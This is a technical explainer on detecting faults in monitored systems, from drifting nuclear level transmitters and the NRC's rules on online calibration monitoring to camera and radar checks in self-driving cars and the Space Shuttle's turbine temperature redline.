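Comparing a drifting sensor with an average can even make the sensor look better. *Instrument Monitoring Methods and Best Practices* (2025), from the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, replays a real failure among four water-level transmitters on a steam generator. The faulty transmitter drifted towards the simple average of the four, so its residual shrank. A pattern-recognition model trained on the normal relations among the same transmitters kept predicting the correct level and exposed the drift. This is only one event, in a vendor's test of its own software. The simple average also ignores the normal offsets between transmitters, and learning those offsets from healthy data would have removed at least that weakness.

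### Testing the residual as it accumulates

A small residual means little in a single reading, but it gains weight if it persists. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, adds up the evidence until it is strong enough for a decision. It compares two explanations of the residual r: a mean of zero, or a mean of m, the offset that the monitor should detect. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the logarithm of the ratio of their likelihoods for one reading is

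[r² − (r − m)²] / 2σ² = (m/σ²)(r − m/2)

The test adds this amount to a running sum after each reading:

Sₙ = Sₙ₋₁ + (m/σ²)(rₙ − m/2)

The test raises an alarm when the sum reaches ln[(1 − γ)/α] and accepts the sensor as healthy when the sum falls to ln[γ/(1 − α)], where α is the acceptable probability of a false alarm and γ is the acceptable probability of a missed detection. After either result, the sum returns to zero and the test starts again.

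Suppose a level transmitter has noise of 0.2% of its range and the monitor should detect an offset of 0.1%. With α at 0.1% and γ at 1%, the limits are 6.9 and −4.6, and each reading adds 2.5(r − 0.05). If the offset is 0.1%, the sum rises by an average of 0.125 per reading and reaches the alarm limit after about 55 readings, or just over two days if readings are hourly. A fixed threshold with the same 0.1% chance of a false alarm per reading would have to be about 0.62%, and the drifting transmitter's readings would cross it only about once every 200 hours.

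If the transmitter drifts by 0.1% per year, the test mostly reports a healthy sensor for the first six months, because the average step is negative until the offset passes 0.05%. Spillover lengthens the delay, because if a third of the drift leaks into the prediction, as in the three-sensor example, the offset has to pass 0.075%. Once the offset passes 0.15%, the tests for downward drift on the healthy sensors also start to move towards an alarm.

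False alarms also become frequent when a plant monitors many sensors. A healthy sensor completes a test about every 37 hours, so a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per test means one roughly every four years. A plant that monitors 100 sensors for drift in both directions would have one about every eight days. These figures assume that the noise is independent from hour to hour. If the model's error persists for days, as it often does when operating conditions change, the test counts the same error many times and false alarms are more frequent.

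An alarm from this test means only that the residual is probably real. Attributing it to the sensor depends on the model and its stored data. In the study's third volume, Hines, Garvey and colleagues (2008) examine two problems with that data: some stored readings may be faulty, or the plant may move outside the conditions they cover. If a sensor was already drifting when the plant recorded the snapshots, the drift becomes part of the model's baseline. Kernel regression also averages its snapshots, so it cannot predict a value outside their range. If the plant in the example moved to 5, every prediction would stay at or below 3 and all three working sensors would appear to read high. Adding new snapshots fixes this but, like other baseline updates, risks absorbing a fault.

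### What the nuclear regulator accepted

In 1998 EPRI asked the NRC to let plants that monitored their transmitters online calibrate them less often. Technicians would still calibrate at least one sensor in each redundant group every fuel cycle, rotating through the group, and would recalibrate any sensor that the monitor flagged. No sensor would go more than eight years without calibration. With an 18-month fuel cycle, rotating through a group of four would take six years.

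The NRC's staff objected that online monitoring tests a sensor mostly at its normal operating value, while the limit that shuts down the reactor lies elsewhere in its range. The predictions are also less accurate than a calibration standard, and technicians would inspect the instruments less often. In 2000 the staff nevertheless accepted the general concept, concluding that it gives more assurance over a whole operating cycle than one calibration per refuelling. They did not endorse any algorithm, and they set 14 requirements. These are the ones that bear most directly on drift:

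- The algorithm must distinguish a change in the process from drift in the instrument.
- Plants must exclude sensors that normally read near the top or bottom of their range, unless they can justify including them.
- The deviation that a plant accepts must give high confidence that the true drift is within the amount its safety calculations assume.
- Before first use and before each scheduled check, staff must test the software with simulated signals of known accuracy.

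The NRC review describes two limits on the residual. Crossing the inner one puts the sensor on the list for calibration, and crossing the outer one makes it officially inoperable. If the sources of error are independent, the outer limit is

L = √(D² + C² + T² − P² − O²)

D is the drift allowance, C is the calibration accuracy, and T is the accuracy of the test equipment. P is the uncertainty of the model's prediction, and O is a penalty for observing the sensor at only one operating point. If a plant checks the residuals every three months in an 18-month cycle, it may use only 15/18 of the full drift allowance, because the sensor can drift further before the next check.

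With an allowance of 1% of the sensor's range, D is 0.83%. If C and T are each 0.25% and O is 0.2% (again invented values), a prediction uncertainty of 0.4% gives a limit of 0.79%. Doubling the uncertainty to 0.8% cuts the limit to 0.37%, and if the uncertainty exceeds 0.88%, no limit is possible. Hines, Garvey and colleagues (2008) compared kernel regression, state estimation and neural networks in the study's second volume, and concluded that monitoring to extend calibration intervals is pointless if nobody knows the model's uncertainty.

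US plants made little use of the 2000 approval. Shumaker explains in *Resolving the Regulatory Issues with Implementation of Online Monitoring Technologies* that the industry considered a few of its requirements too restrictive and expensive. Shumaker's employer, Analysis and Measurement Services Corporation (AMS), submitted a narrower proposal in 2020 that covers only pressure, level and flow transmitters. The method compares each transmitter with the average of its group, including during startup and shutdown, when the readings cover more of the range. The NRC issued its final evaluation in August 2021 and found the method acceptable within stated limits.

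The main safeguard is a "backstop", a maximum interval after which technicians must calibrate at least one transmitter in each group even if the monitor has found nothing. It guards against drift that all the transmitters share. The NRC's *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* also requires plants to attribute an unexplained calibration error to the transmitter until tests show that another device in the signal path caused it. Drift monitoring can identify 31 of the 35 known ways these transmitters fail. One of the other four is a blocked internal passage, which slows the transmitter's response, so the method includes a separate analysis of how quickly each transmitter follows small fluctuations.

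The strongest field evidence comes from Sizewell B in Britain, where manual calibration and online monitoring ran side by side. The two agreed in 81.8% of calibrations. In 17.7%, the monitor erred on the side of caution by flagging a transmitter that needed no adjustment, and in 0.5% it missed one that did. That 0.5% may still be a sizeable share of the transmitters that needed adjustment. If one in ten did, which is roughly the rate AMS gives for nuclear plants in general, the monitor missed one in 20 of them.

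AMS says Units 1 and 2 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia were the first in the US to use the approved method. It now reports approvals for six reactor units and applications for 11 more. Pattern recognition is at an earlier stage. The NRC's *Audit Report Summary from June 3, 2024, Preapplication Discussions* (2024) concerns a monitoring programme proposed by an association of pressurised-water reactor owners. In July 2025 the association's chairman sent the NRC the Westinghouse comparison with a cover letter, Lynde's *Transmittal of "Instrument Monitoring Methods and Best Practices"* (2025). The 2021 approval does not cover pattern-recognition models, so plants that want to use them to relax their calibration schedules need a separate review.

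### Slow wear beneath fast operation

Calibration monitoring tracks slow changes in the sensors. Other research tracks slow changes in the machine, which are small compared with the effects of load, speed and weather. The residual, which is the difference between the measurements and the predictions of a healthy-machine model, often mixes the effects of wear and operating conditions, because the effect of wear depends on how the machine is running. Bridges are especially difficult because traffic keeps them moving and their response never reaches a steady state.

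In *Disentangling Slow and Fast Temporal Dynamics in Degradation Inference*, Zhao and Fink (2025) treat degradation as a hidden state that changes according to its own equation. Their model has two layers of neural networks. The slow layer computes a degradation level from the history of use, under a constraint that the level can only rise. The fast layer predicts the sensor readings from the current degradation level and operating inputs. The slow layer advances in long time steps and the fast layer in short ones, which saves computation and keeps the training stable.

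The model learns both layers from sensor data, without data on the true degradation. Zhao and Fink tested it on a bridge and a turbofan engine. They report that in both cases the hidden state tracked the true degradation more accurately than residual-based methods did, and that the model also worked in operating conditions absent from its training data.

The separation relies on the assumptions that degradation is slow, never reverses and depends on use. Thermocouple error that grows with every hour of heat also fits these assumptions, so the slow layer could count it as wear. The method therefore needs sensors that stay in calibration or a separate check on them. Maintenance can also violate the assumption that degradation never reverses. Washing a dirty compressor restores some of its performance, but a degradation state that can only rise cannot reflect that recovery.

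### Evidence from outside the monitor

A calibration measures the sensor error b directly, which leaves the health change h as the only unknown. If a transmitter reads 0.5% high at a known pressure and the plant's trend shows a rise of 0.8%, the remaining 0.3% needs another explanation. Calibrations can also be wrong. In the comparisons that AMS gave the regulator, monitoring and manual calibration rarely disagreed, and when they did, a plausible cause was usually a problem with the manual work, such as an imprecise procedure or unsuitable test equipment.

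Inspection can help distinguish sensor drift from real wear by measuring the wear itself. At the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, one monitoring system detected both a failed coolant temperature sensor and failing seals on a reactor coolant pump. Because the same software can respond to either kind of fault, technicians need to examine the hardware before deciding what to repair.

Comparing engines across a fleet can help separate drift from wear without taking anything apart. The drift studies that AMS cited found that errors in nuclear pressure transmitters grow in random directions, whereas wear usually pushes a given reading one way. Suppose 25 engines have flown the same routes for the same time, and their thermometers have drifted independently with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. The drift in the fleet average has a standard deviation of only 2 degrees. If that average has risen by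 15 degrees, most of the rise is probably wear. An engine whose reading has risen by 45 degrees has either unusual wear or a bad thermometer, so its thermometer is the one to calibrate first.

This comparison fails if the sensors share a defect that makes them drift the same way. At the Millstone 3 reactor in Connecticut, oil slowly leaked from the sealed modules of a group of pressure transmitters between March and October 1987, causing the entire group to drift together. Comparing those transmitters with one another could not have revealed the leak, but calibrating any one of them against an outside standard could have. The plant stayed within its design limits.

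## When the monitored component is a learned perception system

A technician can calibrate a pressure transmitter by applying a known pressure, but there is no check this simple for a self-driving car's view of the road. The car's cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses) produce images and clouds of points. In a step called perception, a neural network turns these into a list of objects with positions and speeds. The learned observers described earlier used networks to diagnose machinery, but here the network is part of what the monitor has to check.

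For a camera, the chain from the scene to the output is

o = f(c(s))

where s is the scene, c is the camera, which turns the scene into an image, and f is the network, which turns the image into a list of objects, o. Suppose the car starts to miss pedestrians that it would have detected last week. The camera may have changed, perhaps because its lens is scratched or a knock has turned it slightly. The scene may be unlike the images from which the network learned, as when a network trained on dry streets meets snow. Or the network itself may have become worse, for example after an update that improved it at night and weakened it by day. The monitor has only the image c(s) and the output o, so one bad output could have any of the three causes.

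### Evidence for each explanation

Comparing places, times and vehicles can help separate them:

| Evidence | Faulty sensor | Unfamiliar surroundings | Worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the image | Often the same pixels in every scene | Moves with the scene | No fixed position |
| Start | A knock, a repair or slow ageing | Arrival in a new place or new weather | An update or a restart |
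| End | A repair or cleaning | Departure, or a change in the weather | A return to the old version |
| Other cars | Usually normal | Affected in the same place | Affected if they run the same version |

None of these signs is conclusive. A scratched lens may matter only when the sun is low, which looks like a problem with the surroundings, and a bad batch of cameras can affect many cars at once.

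Many monitors score how much an image differs from the training data. This score cannot distinguish a faulty sensor from an unfamiliar scene, because both produce unusual images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists blurred cameras, worn sensor mountings and changes in the environment among the causes of a shift away from the training data.

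The type of image damage is more informative than a general score for unfamiliar input. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) trained an object detector so that its internal features reflected image quality. Damaged images clustered by type of damage, although the training data had no labels for those types. This gave a stronger signal of damage than general scores did. Even so, a cluster for blur would not necessarily show whether the lens was out of focus or the air was foggy.

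In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish three types of monitor, using the example of a network that finds the runway as an aircraft lands. The first checks whether the aircraft is within its specified operating conditions, the second whether the image resembles the training data, and the third whether the network is likely to fail on this particular image. They separate the last two because a network can handle some unfamiliar images well and fail on some familiar ones. A score for how unfamiliar an image is therefore gives only a rough guide to whether the output is wrong.

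### The innovation gate

If the car has more than one sensor, it can check the network's output against a prediction. The usual test uses the residual of a Kalman filter, which engineers call the innovation. It is the difference between the measurement z and the filter's prediction ẑ:

ν = z − ẑ

How large an innovation should be depends on the uncertainty of both the prediction and the measurement. If P is the covariance matrix of the prediction error and R that of the measurement noise, the innovation has covariance

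S = P + R

(This holds when the sensor measures the predicted quantities directly. Otherwise the filter first converts P into the sensor's units.) The filter combines the innovation and its covariance into one number, the normalised innovation squared:

d² = νᵀS⁻¹ν

For a single measured quantity, d² is the innovation divided by its standard deviation, then squared. If the filter's assumptions are correct and the noise is normally distributed, d² follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are measured quantities. For two quantities, the chance that d² exceeds a limit L is e^(−L/2), so setting L to −2 ln 0.01 = 9.21 rejects 1% of good measurements.

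Suppose a car is following another around a left-hand bend, and its camera network reports how far ahead and how far to the left the other car is. The main uncertainty is the other car's speed. If it is further ahead than predicted, the bend will also have taken it further left, so the two prediction errors tend to have the same sign. In square metres, with a semicolon between the rows of each matrix, let

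P = [3, 1.2; 1.2, 0.75]

R = [1, 0; 0, 0.25]

S = [4, 1.2; 1.2, 1]

The standard deviations of the innovation are 2 metres ahead and 1 metre sideways. Inverting S gives

d² = (ν₁² − 2.4ν₁ν₂ + 4ν₂²) / 2.56

| Innovation | Each part, in standard deviations | d² | Result at a limit of 9.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m further ahead, 1.5 m further left | 1.5 and 1.5 | 2.81 | Accept |
| 3 m further ahead, 1.5 m further right | 1.5 and 1.5 | 11.25 | Reject |

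A separate limit for each direction would treat these readings alike. The gate rejects the second because a faster car would have followed the bend to the left.

At ten frames a second, a 1% limit would still reject a good reading about every ten seconds, but with independent noise it would reject three in a row only about once every 28 hours. The detector in *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) therefore labels a data stream "suspect" only after several rejections in a row and "fault" after a longer run. The label moves back towards "healthy" only after a run of good readings. If the filter's own uncertainty is too large, the detector declares no new faults.

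A moving average of d² can reveal slower changes. With two measured quantities, the average should stay close to 2, and over 100 independent readings its standard deviation is 0.2. If the variance of the errors grows to one and a half times what the filter assumes, the average rises to 3, five standard deviations above its expected value, while the gate would still accept about 95% of the individual readings.

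A failed gate means only that the measurement and the prediction disagree. The camera may be right and the prediction wrong because the other car braked hard. A timing error can also cause the disagreement. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radar measurement taken at 1.000 seconds that reaches the filter at 1.030 seconds. If the filter treats the arrival time as the measurement time and the gap to the other car is closing at 30 metres per second, the distance is wrong by 0.9 metres even though the radar is working perfectly.

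### Rain on the camera

The textbook also describes a storm in which a camera's measurements occasionally fail the gate while the radar's measurements keep passing. The system increases R for the camera, which reduces the camera's weight, and relies more on the radar for distance and speed. When the rain clears and the camera's d² returns to normal, the camera's weight rises again.

Radar is a good reference for checking lidar and cameras because it relies on different physical principles. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) cites studies in which rain and fog had negligible effects on radar but moderate to severe effects on lidar and cameras. If two cameras disagreed in the rain, there would be less reason to trust either, because rain can degrade both.

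The radar shows that something is wrong in the camera's chain, f(c(s)), but not which part. The lens may be wet, the rain may be hiding the road, or the network may have seen too little rain in training. The system can reduce the camera's weight without knowing the cause, since the response is the same in each case. The camera's later behavior can help narrow down the cause. If the camera recovers as soon as the rain stops, the weather was probably responsible. If it keeps failing on a dry road, the lens or the network needs checking.

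Giving a bad camera less weight measurably improves object detection. *RAF* (2026) tested systems that combine a camera with other sensors. When the whole image was blocked, the versions that did not weight the camera by its reliability performed worse than a system with no camera. The version that did use this weighting performed almost as well as the system with no camera, and it outperformed that system when only part of the image was blocked.

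The response can also have more than two levels. *Image-Domain Tilt Constrained Distributed Fusion for Maneuvering UAV Tracking with Multi-Camera Electro-Optical* (2026) uses two limits on d² for a group of cameras that track a drone. The filter accepts a camera's data normally below the lower limit, accepts them with a larger R between the two limits, and rejects them above the upper one.

Increasing R also makes the gate accept larger deviations from the filter's prediction. In the example of the bend, multiplying R by four reduces d² for the rejected reading from 11.25 to 3.9, so the same reading now passes even though the camera has not improved. A monitor should therefore record how far it has increased R as well as how often readings fail the gate.

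### Trusting a sensor less or estimating its bias

Reducing a sensor's weight works for random errors. If the error is a steady offset, or bias, the filter can instead estimate it by adding the bias b to the quantities it tracks and treating b as changing only slowly.

Suppose the camera and the radar each measure the distance to the car ahead with a noise of 1 metre, and the camera also reads 2 metres too far. The true distance is 40 metres. Leaving noise aside, the two responses give these results:

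| Response | Combined distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust both equally | 41 m | 0.71 m |
| Treat the camera's noise as 3 m | 40.2 m | 0.95 m |
| Estimate the bias and subtract it | 40 m | About 0.71 m |

Giving the camera less weight still leaves a tenth of its error in the result and loses most of the benefit of a second sensor. Estimating the bias avoids both problems. If the noise is independent from frame to frame, averaging the difference between the two sensors' readings over 100 frames gives the bias to within about 0.14 metres.

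This works only because the radar also measures the distance. With the camera alone, the filter would again have one equation with two unknowns. The bias must also be steady. Rain produces errors that change from frame to frame, so an estimate of b would mostly follow the noise. The method is better suited to a bent camera bracket, which causes a steady error. A camera that has turned by one degree places every object 40 metres away about 0.7 metres to one side. The innovations indicate which response fits. If they keep the same sign, the likely cause is a bias, and if they are large but scattered around zero, the likely cause is noise.

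Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot whose camera and lidar drift out of alignment over several weeks as temperatures change. The camera's average d² rises, and the filter adds six unknowns, three for position and three for rotation, and estimates them while the robot operates. *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (2025) similarly runs the test separately for each sensor to find the faulty one, then estimates the gyroscope's bias so that the spacecraft can keep using the gyroscope.

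### A catalogue of faults for cameras, lidar and radar

A monitor that has to distinguish these cases needs examples of each. Public driving datasets contain plenty of bad weather but few broken sensors. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, address this with a classification of faults in outward-facing sensors and free software that adds the faults to recorded data. The software has 94 routines:

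| Class | Example | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Cracked lens, ageing laser | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| Environmental | Fog, glare, dirt on the sensor's window | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Calibration | Sensor knocked out of alignment | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Software | Lost, late or repeated frames | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Synergistic | Cracked lens that also lets in moisture | 3 | 3 | 3 |

"Synergistic" faults are combinations in which one problem changes the effect of another. Possenti and colleagues use "fault" broadly enough to include fog, which can spoil a measurement even when nothing is wrong with the sensor. Their software class covers only the sensor's own software, not errors by the neural network, so the catalogue describes the first of the three explanations and part of the second.

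Most faults come in four levels of severity, from mild to extreme. The software applies a fault to a run of consecutive frames, and an ageing laser can worsen gradually during the run. A cracked lens keeps the same pattern from frame to frame, while short-lived disturbances change. To simulate a silent camera failure, the software repeats the last good frame, the image equivalent of a frozen value. Another routine delivers camera frames up to 0.8 seconds late. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, an obstacle would then be up to 8 metres nearer than it appears.

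Each altered frame carries a label with the type of fault, the affected part of the sensor and the severity, so engineers can measure how many faults of each class a monitor detects and how quickly. Possenti and colleagues have not yet run such a test. They demonstrate the software on one camera image, one lidar scan and one radar scan from Boreas, a set of recorded drives, with one severe fault from each class. For some of the lidar and radar pictures, they tried 100 random patterns and chose the one with the most visible effect. They have not calibrated the severity levels against real damaged sensors, so a monitor that detects every "moderate" fault in the software may miss moderate faults on the road.

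Possenti and colleagues also explain why combining sensors, known as sensor fusion, doesn't replace diagnosis. Fusion can hide a fault by giving the bad sensor less weight, but it doesn't identify which sensor is faulty or why. A car with a dirty camera and a good radar may continue to drive well, but it has lost its backup. If water on the radar's cover then weakens the radar signal, both sensors will be impaired.

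Fusion usually relies on the assumption that sensors fail independently and otherwise agree. Three of the fault classes can break this assumption. Software faults can delay or corrupt data before fusion begins. Calibration faults shift one sensor's objects relative to another's while each sensor appears healthy. Synergistic faults can resemble normal variation in the scene, so the system may mistake their effects for real objects.

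The classes therefore need different checks. A monitor can find calibration faults by comparing sensors and software faults by checking timestamps and frame order. For hardware and environmental faults, Possenti and colleagues suggest health measures for each sensor. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) describes one such monitor for cameras, which estimates the type and severity of image damage before the network's output visibly fails.

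### Checking an estimator by its output alone

The gate relies on the filter's own covariances, which are often too optimistic. *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot* (Lanegger, Oleynikova and colleagues, 2026) examines state estimators, the programs that calculate a robot's own position and speed. In one test flight, the robot's true position moved outside the range that its estimator reported as nearly certain. The paper describes the bias estimates as a "dumping ground" for errors with other causes. If the camera provides misleading data, the program can adjust its estimate of the motion sensor's bias until the innovations are small again. The engine filter did much the same when it shifted its health parameters to match a false reading.

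Their alternative needs only the estimator's velocity output. The estimators they studied combine a motion sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, with a camera, lidar or radar. When the two sources disagree, the velocity estimate jumps back and forth. The method calculates how much of the velocity signal's power over the last second lies at frequencies above those of the robot's normal movement, and reports a failure if that amount exceeds a threshold.

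Lanegger and colleagues recorded 23 minutes of outdoor flight with three estimators running on the same robot. They had no record of the true motion, so they compared the estimators in steps of 0.1 seconds. When two agreed to within 0.2 metres per second and the third did not, they labelled the third as failing. They labelled by hand the cases where several had clearly failed. This gave about 17 minutes of healthy data and 1.5 minutes of failing data.

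| Estimator | Frequencies used | Failing data detected | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Above 10 Hz | 60% | 71% |
| Lidar | Above 25 Hz | 58% | 84% |
| Radar | Above 25 Hz | 51% | 61% |
| One setting for all three | Above 4 Hz | 50% | 78% |

The method can also work without examples of failure. When Lanegger and colleagues set the lidar estimator's threshold so that 1.5% of healthy data exceeded it, they detected 56.5% of the failing data, and 86% of the alarms were correct. The share of correct alarms depends on how common failures are. If the estimator failed only 1% of the time, about 28% of alarms would be correct at the same detection and false alarm rates.

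The method misses many slow drifts and complete losses of a sensor, because neither makes the velocity jumpy. On a separate flight with known positions, it classified 85% of the data correctly but raised false alarms around take-off, probably because the estimator's bias estimates had not yet settled. Since it treats the estimator as a black box, it cannot identify the cause of a failure. It is most useful alongside the innovation gate, because it may respond when the estimator has masked a disagreement by adjusting a bias.

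### Measuring the signal before and after it becomes data

Measuring at more points along the chain can narrow down the cause. Darvishi's *From Sensors to Silicon* (2026) describes a small device that runs a neural network next to its sensor. One circuit measures the physical signal from the sensor and checks its quality, drift, gaps and timing. Separate counters monitor the digital path that carries the data to the network.

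If the physical signal is poor, the sensor is probably at fault. If the signal is good but the digital data have gaps or errors, the fault is probably in the interface. If the signal and data both look normal but the network's output is strange, the likely cause is unfamiliar input or a problem with the network or the chip that runs it. This last conclusion is the least certain, because a good electrical signal doesn't prove that the lens is clean.

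Darvishi tested the idea by introducing faults. On a scale from 0 to 1, degrading the sensor changed the sensor-health measurements by 0.96 and measures of the network's output, such as its confidence, by 0.81. Changing the input data or the model changed the output measures by 0.93 but had little effect on the sensor-health measurements. Because both problems strongly affect the output measures, those measures alone aren't enough to tell the problems apart.

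The full system wrongly reported a data or model change in 3.4% of the cases with a degraded sensor, and a degraded sensor in 3.1% of the cases with a data or model change. It also looked for cyberattacks, hardware faults and overload. For one image-recognition network, it identified the exact combination of causes in 92.7% of cases, compared with 69.8% for a version that used only the network's output. The full system also monitored the processor, memory, power, temperature and communications, so the difference is not due to the extra sensor measurements alone. All the faults were artificial, and Darvishi calls the accuracies for pairs of simultaneous causes provisional.

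Darvishi puts unfamiliar input and a mismatched model in the same class, so the system can distinguish a bad sensor from either one but cannot tell those two apart.

### Replaying stored inputs with known answers

Replaying stored inputs can isolate a change in the model. Before the car enters service, engineers save a set of images and the network's outputs for them. Later, the monitor feeds the same images directly into the network. The test doesn't involve the camera or the surroundings, so if the outputs differ from the saved ones, the network, its software or the chip that runs it has changed. If they match, the new problem must come from the live input.

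A second test uses the live camera and a scene with known contents, such as a printed pattern on a garage wall. Together, the two tests give four results:

| Stored images | Image of a known scene | Main suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Same outputs | Correct | The surroundings on the road |
| Same outputs | Wrong | The camera |
| Worse outputs | Correct | The model, its software or the chip |
| Worse outputs | Wrong | More than one part |

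After an update, engineers expect some outputs to change, so they should compare the new outputs with the correct answers. Suppose each of 1,000 images shows one pedestrian, and the old version finds 980 of the pedestrians while the new one finds 950. Because both versions process the same images, engineers can count the changes directly. If the new version misses 40 pedestrians that the old one found and finds 10 that the old one missed, the difference is very unlikely to be chance, since two equally good versions would produce a split this uneven less than once in 10,000 comparisons. Engineers can also examine the 40 images to see what the update made worse.

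The stored data should be as close as possible to the camera's raw output. If engineers save images after the software has corrected their colours and size, the test will miss faults in that correction. They also need to keep the images out of the training data, because a network trained on them could pass the test while performing worse on the road.

A pass on the stored images doesn't show that the network can handle the current scene. If those images contain no snow, the network can reproduce every old answer and still fail in snow. A similar problem can arise if a camera update changes the colours of live images. The unchanged network will still pass on the stored images, which have the old colours, even though it no longer suits the camera.

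On the road, a monitor has no correct answer to compare the perception system's output with. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tested a monitor for driving models that explain their decisions in words. The monitor compared the model's explanation for a clean image with its explanation for a damaged copy, and raised an alarm if they differed widely. With mild noise, it caught 78.7% of unsafe events and raised false alarms in 4.1% of normal cases. A car in fog has no clean copy of the same view, so the paper suggests comparing explanations from one frame to the next, or training a small network to predict when the driving model will go wrong.

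### A monitor that fails with the model

A small network that predicts another network's failures can share its weaknesses. If both use the same camera, mud on the lens hides a pedestrian from both. If both learned from the same data, they may also share gaps. For example, if the people who labelled the training images left out riders on electric scooters, the perception network could learn to treat the riders as background, and the monitor could learn that ignoring them is normal. Dario and colleagues note that monitors of this kind look for patterns from the model's training, and that vision has no straightforward alternative to neural networks to serve as an independent check.

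The common-cause problem arises here too. Suppose a network misses 1,000 of every million pedestrians, and its monitor fails to flag 7% of misses when the two fail independently. Then 70 misses per million pedestrians go unflagged. If a fifth of the misses instead come from a blocked lens that also blinds the monitor, all 200 of those go unflagged, along with 7% of the other 800, for a total of 256.

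Engineers can make a monitor partly independent of the perception system it checks. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) compares a detector with a separate, general-purpose vision model to predict when the detector will miss people. This makes the monitor less dependent on the detector's training, but a blocked camera would still affect both models.

Another option is to replace the learned monitor with rules about how objects behave. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) tested a monitor that follows the network's reported objects over time. In 100 difficult simulated runs, the network failed 31 times without internal warning, and the monitor raised an alarm in more than 93% of those failures. In one case, a nearby pedestrian disappeared from the output while still in the area. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 normal runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%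 per run. A rule about disappearing pedestrians doesn't depend on the training data, but it can't help if the network never detected the pedestrian.

Radar or lidar provides a more independent check because it does not use the camera, but it may still share a power supply, clock or mounting with the camera. If the shared clock is wrong, for example, both sensors can report the other car in the same wrong place.

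## When an alarm may shut the machine down

Monitoring rarely proves that a machine is failing. The methods described so far produce a probability or a short list of explanations, and a dangerous fault may leave no time to narrow the list. An automatic shutdown therefore has to rest on evidence that could be wrong. Whether to shut down depends on how likely the fault is to be real and on how harmful it would be to stop a healthy machine or leave a failing one running.

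### The shutdown threshold

Let π be the probability that the fault is real, given everything the monitor has measured. C_false is how much more it costs to shut down a healthy machine than to leave it running. C_miss is how much more it costs to miss a fault than to shut the failing machine down in time.

Shutting down is a mistake only if the fault is not real, so its expected cost is (1 − π)C_false. Continuing is a mistake only if the fault is real, so its expected cost is πC_miss. Shutting down is the better choice when

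πC_miss > (1 − π)C_false

Adding πC_false to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives

π > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a missed fault and a needless shutdown cost the same, the threshold for shutting down is a 50% probability that the fault is real. If a missed fault costs 20 times as much, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. Shutting down would then be right even if 19 out of 20 shutdowns turned out to be needless.

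C_miss includes only the damage that a shutdown would prevent. If a turbine has already broken apart, cutting off its fuel prevents little further damage, so C_miss is small and the threshold is high. The rule also assumes that the decision must be made now. If the machine can safely run for another second, waiting for more readings may be better than deciding immediately.

### Base rates and false alarms

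Bayes' rule gives the probability π. Let B be the base rate, the share of runs in which the fault really occurs. Let D be the probability of an alarm when the fault is present, and F the probability of an alarm when it is not. After an alarm,

π = DB / [DB + F(1 − B)]

The table uses invented numbers, with D at 95% and a missed fault 20 times as costly as a needless shutdown.

| Base rate B | False alarm rate F | Probability that the fault is real | Better response |
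|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 runs | 1 in 200 | 16% | Shut down |
| 1 in 10,000 runs | 1 in 200 | 1.9% | Keep running |
| 1 in 10,000 runs | 1 in 2,000 | 16% | Shut down |

The first two rows describe the same monitor on two machines. On the more reliable machine, nearly all of the monitor's alarms are false, so it should not be able to shut the machine down. Making the sensors ten times less prone to false alarms restores the original probability that an alarm is real. So if engineers make a machine more reliable, they may also need to improve its monitor, or an automatic shutdown that used to be worthwhile will do more harm than good.

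### The Space Shuttle's temperature redline

*Probabilistic Risk Analysis of Flying the Space Shuttle With and Without Fuel* (Howell, 1987) makes this comparison for a real redline. Each of the Shuttle's three main engines had a turbine that drove its high-pressure fuel pump, and two sensors measured the temperature of the gas leaving that turbine. If the gas became too hot, the turbine blades could break. *The Development of Power Specific Redlines for SSME Safety Monitoring* (Maul and Bosch, 1989) gives the limit as 816 °C, which was 56 °C below the highest temperature the blades could withstand.

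The engine's computer, called its controller, applied three rules:

1. If a sensor read above 1,338 °C, which was impossible, the controller disqualified it at once and ignored it from then on.
2. If a sensor read above the redline but below that value for at least 40 milliseconds, it counted as a vote for shutdown.
3. If every sensor that was still qualified had voted, the controller shut the engine down.

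When both sensors were good, a shutdown required both to vote for it. If one was disqualified, the other could shut the engine down alone. If both were disqualified, the engine kept running with no protection against overheating.

The 40-millisecond wait is a persistence requirement, which Maul and Bosch describe as three consecutive readings. If electrical noise made one reading in 1,000 falsely high, at random, the chance of three in a row would be about one in a billion. Persistence doesn't screen out a drifting sensor, because its error outlasts any reasonable wait. A longer wait also gives a real fault more time to do damage, so the wait has to be short compared with the time the turbine can survive the fault.

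Disqualification worked well for the most common fault. Each sensor contained a thin platinum wire whose electrical resistance rose with temperature, so a broken wire could produce an impossibly high temperature reading. Of 26 old-model sensors that failed, 22 had readings that jumped straight past the upper limit of 1,338 °C and posed no danger to a healthy engine. The other four gave readings in the redline region long enough to vote for shutdown before jumping past the limit.

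### What Howell calculated

Howell assumed that each type of sensor failure was as likely at one moment as at any other, and estimated the rates from about 73 hours of sensor operation. The records contained 28 overheating events. NASA engineers thought six of these could recur in flight, five of them in the fuel turbine. Five events in 687 test firings is a rate of 0.7% per firing, but most of the firings were much shorter than the 520 seconds of a launch. Howell adjusted for this and put the risk at 1.1% per engine per launch.

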